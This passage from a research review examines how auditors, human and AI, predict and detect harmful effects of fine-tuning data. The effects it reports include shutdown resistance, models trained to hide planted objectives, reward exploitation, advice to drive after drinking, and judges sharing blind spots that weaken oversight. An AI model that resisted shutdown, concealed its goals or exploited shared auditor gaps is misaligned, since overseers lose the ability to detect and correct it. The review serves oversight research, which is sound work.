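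Only the first criterion decides whether a dataset enters the collection. The other two are scores, so the collection also contains datasets that look odd or have obvious effects.

All three auditors failed to predict the effect of one dataset of friendly answers to everyday questions, such as what to cook with a rotisserie chicken. A model trained on it told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that driving home was fine. The model may have learned to reassure users, since one training answer begins "Yes, that'll work perfectly! No problem at all!" Of the model's 80 test answers, 27 showed the behavior at least faintly. Other effects are much weaker. For a dataset that makes the model threaten users, only three of 96 answers scored above zero, the fewest a dataset could have and still be included.

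All three auditors missed the intended behavior for 20% of the datasets. If each had guessed at random, all three would have missed it for about 67%, so reading the data clearly helped. But they knew that every dataset had one of eight listed effects. In a harder version, Claude Opus 4.8 had no list and could make four guesses about each dataset. Its best guess fully matched the behavior for 19% of the datasets and partly matched it for 37%. For the rest, the match was weak or absent.

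### Researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same datasets

For comparison, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning researchers and excluded four who missed a behavior that one dataset openly displayed. The remaining 21, mostly PhD students, made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. For each prediction, they saw ten examples from the dataset, could open the rest, and chose one of the eight behaviors. They typically spent 2.6 minutes on a dataset and looked beyond the first ten examples in 35% of cases.

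The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, was right 86% of the time.

Guessing does so well because most datasets cause several behaviors. After the study, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on each dataset twice more and tested it for all eight behaviors. A prediction counted as correct if it named the intended behavior or any other that appeared in both runs. On average, about four of the eight possible answers were correct for each dataset.

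The 95% interval for the researchers' lead over guessing is roughly 6 to 20 points. They had some idea of when they were right, since their accuracy rose with their stated confidence.

Their results also support using language models to measure surprise. The researchers beat guessing by 24 points on datasets that all three auditors had read correctly, but by only 5 points on those that all three had missed. The paper reverses these two figures in one sentence, but according to the preceding sentence and the graph's caption, accuracy fell as the datasets became more surprising. After learning the answers, the researchers also rated the datasets that the auditors had missed as more surprising, at 3.4 on a five-point scale compared with 2.7 for the easiest ones.

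### What the 86% measures

GPT-5.6 Sol made three predictions for each of the 64 datasets (192 in all) and named the intended behavior in 110 of them. Of the other 82 predictions, 64 were "resisting shutdown". The team counted 44 of these as correct because the dataset did cause that behavior, and it also counted 12 other predictions as correct. This brought the total to 166 correct predictions, or 86%.

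But 43 of the 64 datasets cause the model to resist shutdown, so an auditor that always predicted shutdown resistance, without reading any data, would score 67%, more than the researchers did. When GPT-5.6 Sol predicted shutdown resistance for a dataset with a different intended behavior, it was right 69% of the time, about the same as this baseline. Those 44 correct predictions are therefore little evidence that it understood the data.

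| What counts as correct | Guessing | Always "resisting shutdown" | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any behavior the dataset causes | 50% | 67% | 63% | 86% |
| The intended behavior only | 12.5% | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Scores in the second row are harder to inflate, because repeating one answer does no better there than guessing. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the researchers is also larger in that row, at 36 points compared with 24 in the first. The model therefore does seem to read this data better than people do, although it had all 150 examples and most of the researchers looked at ten. Its 57% in the second row is a better guide than its 86% in the first to how often it can identify a particular effect. But the stricter scoring marks an auditor wrong for predicting a real effect that the search wasn't targeting.

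More expensive models weren't always better auditors. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive of the three, named the intended behavior most often on the study's 64 datasets. Across the whole collection, though, Luna and Terra each did better than Sol on datasets that the search had produced in a particular way. A single prediction is noisy. The team asked Luna about each dataset eight times and estimated a reliability of 0.67 for one answer and 0.94 for the average of eight, where 1 would mean no noise.

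### Common effects and unstable ones

Fine-tuning on many unrelated datasets makes Qwen3-1.7B resist shutdown. Ye and colleagues suspect that the model normally answers questions about being shut down with disclaimers or standard refusals, and that fine-tuning on these datasets makes it engage with the question instead. If so, the effect depends little on what the examples are about.

They also found that ordinary post-training data was enough to push some behaviors over the threshold. They therefore added a stricter rule in a follow-up release, which has 6,915 datasets and 18 behaviors. They fine-tuned 40 models on random samples of Tülu 3's example answers, and a dataset now has to produce a score more than three standard deviations above those models' average. Some of the original 6,575 datasets may have no more effect than a random sample of ordinary data.

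The team then fine-tuned new models on 540 datasets from the follow-up release. Of these datasets, 66% passed the stricter rule again and 75% passed the original one. Most of those that failed had low scores to begin with, so some had probably passed by luck the first time. An auditor who failed to predict an effect in those datasets may therefore not have made a mistake.

Among the datasets whose intended effect did reappear, 96% also caused at least one other behavior, again most often resisting shutdown (71%), followed by endorsing a user's delusions (68%). All three auditors missed the intended behavior for 44% of the 540 datasets, or 28% if any behavior the dataset causes counts as correct.

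Here too, most of the extra credit came from common answers. Of the auditors' 1,030 wrong predictions, 28% named another behavior that the dataset caused, compared with 17% expected by chance. Without the two most common behaviors, the figure was 9%, compared with 12% by chance, so auditors who missed the intended effect showed no sign of having spotted a less common one.

### Forecasting whether a behavior will appear

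The auditors in these tests knew that each dataset had an effect, but a developer usually has to decide whether there is one at all. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns that decision into more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given kind of misbehavior more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy. Some datasets were harmless, some taught a fault in a narrow subject, and others mixed faulty examples into real post-training data.

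To determine the answers to the forecasting questions, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per misbehavior, before and after fine-tuning. The answer was "yes" if the model chose the bad option significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless data would have caused. The forecasters' test questions covered the five strongest models and used datasets that had not been used to train any forecaster. The answer was "yes" for about 22% of these test questions.

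Language models did badly when asked directly whether training on a dataset would cause a given misbehavior. They read 100 examples from the dataset, a description of the target model and the definition of the misbehavior, then gave a probability. Their AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. On a version of the test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time. Models asked to forecast their own behavior had an AUC of 0.448.

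GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than guessing in the test by Ye and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the question asked, since it is easier to identify which behavior a dataset encourages most than to judge whether the dataset encourages it strongly enough to change a particular model.

Chen and colleagues got better forecasts by splitting the problem into parts. An auditor model, GPT-5, searches the dataset and writes a report on anything in it that might corrupt a model. A reader model then scores how consistently the data pushes toward each kind of misbehavior. A simple formula, fitted to results from 12 weaker models, turns these scores and two other numbers into a probability:

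p = σ(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b)

Here α is how often this misbehavior appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs, γ is the reader's score for it, B is the reader's highest score for any of the 16 kinds of misbehavior, and b is how often the target model already misbehaves this way. The weights *w* are fitted, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1.

This method reached an AUC of 0.801 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced version. The formula relies almost entirely on B, so a dataset of flattering financial advice would raise the forecast for deception as well as sycophancy. The method seems to detect mainly that a dataset is harmful in general, and is less able to predict which behavior will result.

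The formula also made the probabilities more accurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The formula scored 0.134, while always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers, ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, with an AUC of 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206. Its probabilities would therefore have been a worse basis for deciding which datasets to reject than a constant forecast.

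### From a forecast to the responsible examples

A forecast covers a whole dataset, but an auditor wants to know which examples to remove. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the forecast and the reasons for it to a language model that checks examples one by one. They tested this on 1,000 examples, of which half were harmless, a quarter were flattering business advice and a quarter were deliberately poor answers to coding questions. The model found more of the bad examples with the forecast than without it, including more of the poor coding answers, which it had tended to overlook.

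The results on real data are less clear. The researchers filtered 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset that had already passed OpenAI's content filter, and fine-tuned four models on what remained. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering with forecasts led to the smallest increase in misbehavior for three models and tied with ordinary filtering for the fourth. But it didn't consistently beat removing the same number of examples at random.

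They also tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one language model holds long conversations with another to provoke bad behavior. Misbehavior rose by 0.09 after training on the data filtered with forecasts and by 0.13 after training on the unfiltered data, but the difference was within the margin of error. The multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to how a model acts in conversation. OpenAI's tests of alignment training, described earlier, showed a similar gap.

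### Reading the data and questioning the model

After fine-tuning, an auditor can question the model as well as read its data. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured what each kind of access contributes. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on eight datasets designed to make the models harmful and on five harmless datasets. A content filter that checks examples one at a time let all eight harmful datasets through. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 then audited each case 20 times and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10.

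| What the agent could use | AUC | Harmful cases detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| The training data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Both | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| Both, plus data summaries, tailored safety tests and code | 0.811 | 56.2% |

The agent learned far more from the data than from unguided questions. These models mostly behaved well unless a prompt followed a pattern from their training, and the agent had to read the data to find that pattern and use it to choose questions. Summaries helped when a dataset contained only a few harmful examples, which the agent tended to miss when it read one line at a time.

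Giving the agent more access also raised the scores of some harmless cases. When it could probe a model freely enough, the agent found that ordinary fine-tuning had slightly weakened the model's safeguards, and it reported this as a risk. Egler and colleagues consider some of these reports justified.

The 56.2% depends on very few errors, because the test included only 100 audits of harmless cases and a 1% limit therefore allows one false alarm. When it could not run code, the agent detected 4.2% of harmful cases at that limit and 59.5% at a 5% limit. Combining audits made the results steadier. A second agent that reviewed ten audits based on the data and questions detected 49.4% of harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

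Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high in practice. If 100 of 10,000 customers submitted harmful datasets, the agent would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag about 99 of the other 9,900, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

The agent did worst on lists of numbers generated by a misaligned teacher model, a case of subliminal learning. When it flagged these lists, it often did so because the wording of the prompts looked suspicious. Those verdicts were correct, but the agent hadn't found the trait hidden in the numbers.

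### When the model hides what the data shows

Other audits examine only the model. In an auditing game, investigators try to discover a behavior that someone deliberately trained into a model. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an agent, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like.

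One benchmark has 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors among them, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models learned not to admit to these behaviors. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 talks to each model and then makes ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations using conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which gets the model to continue many different pieces of text.

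These figures aren't comparable with those for auditors who read data, because the two tasks are difficult for different reasons. The *AuditBench* models learned from conversations that demonstrate the behavior or documents that describe it, so someone who read that data would probably recognize the behavior quickly, but the models conceal it. In the collection by Ye and colleagues, the data gives little sign of the behavior, though the model shows it when someone asks the right question.

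While working on *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues also found a problem that nobody had planted. They had a language model search 11,060 transcripts for unintended behavior. After finishing their answers, some of the audited models went on to write the user's next message. This happened because an average of 11.2% of the training examples in the preference data mistakenly had a user's message marked as a good answer.

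The researchers corrected the data and retrained the models. In the worst-affected model, the share of answers flagged for this behavior fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. The faulty examples were therefore a cause of the behavior. They were also easy to find, being common enough that anyone who read 20 training examples at random would have had about a 90% chance of seeing at least one.

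## When the auditor shares the blind spots of the model

The mistakes in the *AuditBench* training data were plain to a language model that read the transcripts. An audit is less dependable when the auditor and the target model both fail to register a feature, or both treat it as unimportant. One argument holds that such shared blind spots are a general problem for automated audits:

1. An auditor can find a subgroup only if it registers the attribute that the members share.
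2. Models often fail on a subgroup because they don't register that attribute.
3. Developers mostly use the target model itself, or models like it, as auditors.
4. Auditors therefore tend to miss the subgroups that matter most.

Almost by definition, methods that group similar examples can find a subgroup only if the embeddings they use capture the attribute that defines it. If a model gives foggy and clear photographs of cows nearly the same embeddings, no clustering algorithm can separate them. An auditor with correct labels could still count the model's errors, but not identify the kind of example that causes them. Experiments are needed to determine whether models fail for this reason and how similar auditors are to the models they audit.

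### Searching with the classifier's own embeddings

The Domino benchmark offers the most direct test of whether a classifier represents the groups on which it fails. Eyuboglu and colleagues kept the search algorithm fixed and changed only the embeddings. On photographs, embeddings from CLIP and from BiT, a general image model that doesn't use text, beat the classifier's own by nearly 15 points. CLIP and BiT did equally well on trained classifiers.

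The advantage of the outside models probably comes mainly from their broader training rather than from language, since BiT matched CLIP there. Training a network only to detect cows does little to make it distinguish breeds or weather. On chest X-rays, the classifier's own embeddings were the worst of the five kinds at finding rare or mislabelled subgroups. On recordings of brain activity, embeddings learned from recordings and doctors' reports also beat those of a seizure classifier.

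These results show that a model can audit itself poorly and that a different model can do much better. But the outside model may also have gaps. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings learned from captioned web images may carry social biases, and they ask whether a search would be less likely to flag underrepresented groups. If so, the search could be weakest on the same groups as the classifier.

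Even if a group "doesn't register", the argument behind George implies that the embeddings must contain some trace of it if the classifier does worse on it. But the group may not form a separate cluster. For example, photographs of cows in fog may land among the photographs without cows, mixed with all the other cows the classifier missed.

### Differences that a network learns to ignore

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that networks trained on X-rays have this problem. Training pushes a network to give the same answer despite irrelevant differences between images. Its embeddings may therefore suppress irregularities in the image signal, such as unusual noise, even when those irregularities cause errors. The researchers avoided embeddings altogether and grouped X-rays by a description computed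 directly from the pixels:

1. Apply a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into wave patterns ranging from broad shading (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies).
2. Average the strength of the patterns at each frequency, whatever their direction. This gives each image a short profile.
3. Measure the distance between two profiles as 1 minus their correlation. If one profile is exactly twice as strong as another at every frequency, the distance is 0, so only the shape counts.
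4. Cluster the profiles and calculate the classifier's AUC in each cluster.

They trained separate classifiers for three findings, including fluid around the lungs, each on about 39,000 images from one public collection. They tested the classifiers on images from that collection and three others. As a control, they made random groups that matched the clusters in size and share of diseased images. AUC varied more between the frequency clusters than between the random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much. This held for any number of clusters from two to ten and for three network designs.

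That test pooled all four collections, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between hospitals or scanners. A second analysis treated each outside collection separately and combined all images from clusters of fewer than ten into one outlier group. The classifier's AUC on these outliers differed markedly from its average on the main clusters. It was often much lower, but in one Spanish collection it was higher for two of the three findings. An unusual profile is therefore a reason to check an image, but it doesn't show whether the classifier will do worse on it.

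The random groups show that frequency profiles contain information about errors, but they can't show that the network's embeddings lack it. The discovered groups are also hard to act on. Halimi and colleagues found that visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the gaps, so a hospital would have trouble specifying which X-rays to collect more of.

### When the model's own concepts are the better guide

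With many spurious correlations, a model fails because it gives a cue too much weight, not because it fails to detect the cue. A model that relies on grass to recognize cows, for example, has to detect the grass. This probably explains why the gap between the classifier's own embeddings and outside ones shrank so much on Domino's correlated subgroups. On chest X-rays, the classifier's own embeddings were competitive with outside ones for these subgroups.

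Goodfire holds that the target model's own concepts are the best guide to what it will learn. This is plausible where training strengthens or weakens something the model already represents. Subliminal learning is perhaps the best example, since a model trained on lists of numbers generated by another model picks up that model's preference far more strongly when the two share a starting point. An auditor from another model family would be less likely to detect that preference.

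Auditing training data with the model's own concepts can reveal how training will change the model's behavior, but may not reveal whether the change is harmful. Goodfire's researchers used this approach to find that training would make a model give more links, which at first looked like an improvement. They learned that the links were fake only by checking them by hand.

The two approaches therefore suit different subgroups. The target model's own activations are useful for finding the cues it relies on and traits that training will strengthen. Outside embeddings are better for finding rare or mislabelled groups, and measurements of the raw input may help when training has taught the network to ignore a difference. An auditor usually doesn't know in advance which kind of subgroup the data contains, so it makes sense to run the same search with more than one set of embeddings.

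### Faults that capable evaluators overlook

Newer audits use vision-language models for some tasks, such as deciding whether an image meets a condition. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models notice errors. They took text answers about images, and images generated from text, and introduced an error into each. For example, they changed a dalmatian in an answer to a labrador, or made a shadow in a picture point towards the light. People checked the altered versions, more than 4,000 in total.

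The evaluators were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. The table shows how often they failed to penalise the error.

| Task for the evaluator | Altered text | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Score one output at a time, with a plain prompt | 32% to 44% | 46% to 55% |
| Choose between the original and the altered version, with a list of aspects to compare | 12% to 16% | 18% to 26% |

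Comparing two versions works much better than judging one alone, but an auditor reading ordinary training examples has no clean copy to compare them with. Preference data at least comes in pairs. Violations of physics or common sense were the hardest errors to detect in images. Giving the models more room to reason didn't reliably help and generally made the comparisons worse.

In some of these misses, the evaluator mentioned the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged. The averages also don't show whether the four models missed the same errors, which matters for an audit that combines them.

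### How often models make the same mistakes

Developers sometimes audit a model with a closely related one. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the company used the previous version, Opus 4.7, to summarise the new model's training transcripts when screening them for unexpected behavior. Opus 4.7 also scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles, and the company acknowledges that these scores may reflect Opus 4.7's biases.

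*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, even to people.

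This overlap can hide a failing subgroup when a language model decides which answers are right. Suppose a chatbot answers 40 of 100 questions about wills incorrectly, but only 10% of other questions. If the judge gets the same 40 questions wrong and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of them, it will accept 24 of the chatbot's errors as correct. The measured error rate on wills then falls from 40% to 16%, and if the judge grades the other questions correctly, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 6. Kim and colleagues tested judges and found that each one overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

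Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy. Their measure has the form:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that models give to each answer.

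Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this. Models used as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B correct on 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

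Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a wider comparison of six leading models, changing the provider made little difference. Pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, while pairs of Gemini models had 0.40. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07.

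Wrong labels could account for part of this. When a label is wrong, every judge that picks the better answer is counted as making the same error. If two judges each disagree with 8% of the labels, 4% of the labels are wrong, and the judges' real mistakes are independent, their measured errors will still have a correlation of about 0.43. Replacing one of them with a weak judge that disagrees with 34% of the labels lowers the correlation to about 0.09. Both figures are close to the results above, so the true overlap between strong models' errors may be smaller than it seems.

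Other evidence is mixed. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judge models in several languages, found that its five best judges agreed more with each other (κ = 0.46) than with people (κ = 0.28). By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between Claude's and Gemini's deviations across 62 tasks, while a group of other leading models averaged 0.90. Claude and Gemini were the two most faithful models in that study, so strong models don't always err alike.

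None of these studies measured whether an auditor overlooks the same subgroups of training data as the model it audits. They show that it is unsafe to assume models are independent of each other, but not how much more an audit would miss as a result.

### What a second auditor adds

If two auditors each miss a share *p* of subgroups and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

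p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

Suppose the auditor and the model each miss 20% of cases. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, both miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6%.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Share of the first auditor's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.07 | 5.1% | 74% |
| 0.42 | 10.7% | 46% |
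| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% |

For larger groups, Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as *n* correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The study's ten open-weight judges, which were five models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.206 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together were equivalent to 1.4. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, the difference appeared statistically significant when every vote was treated as separate evidence, but not when the test allowed for shared errors.

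A vote among several models can even be less accurate than the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but that figure makes the group look better than it is. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time.

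However, an audit can collect every subgroup that any auditor proposes and test each one on new data, rather than have the auditors vote. That way, a correct suggestion is kept even if only one auditor makes it.

### Side effects in other models

A related question for auditors that read training data is whether an effect comes from the data or from one particular model. Ye and colleagues built their collection by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, then fine-tuned two small Llama models and three larger Qwen models on every dataset. They counted an effect as carrying over if the behavior was significantly more common in a model after fine-tuning than before.

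The side effect appeared in all five models for 72% of the datasets. It appeared in Qwen3-14B, which is about eight times the size of the original model, for 82%. The nineteenth-century persona appeared in all five models for 85% of its datasets, but the advice to drive after drinking appeared in all five for only 55%.

The effect carried over for 84% of the datasets where the auditors predicted it correctly and 53% of those where all three missed it. Some of the missed effects may depend on details of Qwen3-1.7B that a reader of the data couldn't know. Others may be too weak or unstable to reappear in any new model, even a second copy of Qwen3-1.7B.

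These misses aren't clear evidence that the auditors shared a blind spot with the target models. The auditors were all versions of GPT-5.6, while the models they made predictions about came from the Qwen family. The machine learning researchers in the same study also did little better than guessing on datasets that all three auditors had missed, so the data may contain few clues for any reader, human or model. But because the three auditors were so closely related, their joint miss rate of 20% doesn't show what a more varied team would have missed.

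### Reducing the overlap

Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that choosing an auditor from another company, the simplest remedy, does little by itself. Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation more. Adding five small open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a set of comparisons about safety, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

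Using a different kind of model as the auditor may not remove shared blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for making decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study could not determine whether the cause was shared training data, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

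A low average correlation doesn't guarantee safety. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a few judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority vote became less reliable.

Correct labels from outside the models are a stronger check, because their accuracy doesn't depend on what any model can detect. Kim and colleagues recommend using them to measure each judge's error separately for each model it assesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise developers to keep testing on accurately labelled, representative data, because a search that finds nothing may falsely reassure them. A small labelled set can reveal that judges share errors, but it contains too few examples from rare subgroups to find those subgroups reliably.

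Human experts may know things that both models miss, like the radiologist who noticed the chest drains. Khan and colleagues recommend adding human review for fine visual detail and physical plausibility, where their evaluators were weak. Experts are less useful when the data gives little sign of its effect on the model, as with the side effects that researchers and language models both failed to predict.

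Retraining can show that a group of examples matters even if nobody recognises what the examples have in common. Since most side effects in the November collection appeared in several models, developers could first test a suspect dataset on a small model. But only 53% of the unpredicted effects appeared in all five models, so a dataset that causes no side effects in one model may still cause them in another.

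Someone still has to choose which behavior to measure, and a language model often scores the answers, so a blind spot can return at that stage. To reduce false positives in their follow-up release, Ye and colleagues revised the scoring instructions for every behavior against human-labelled transcripts. A program can measure some behaviors without a model's judgment, for example by counting mentions of goblins or checking whether a link works.
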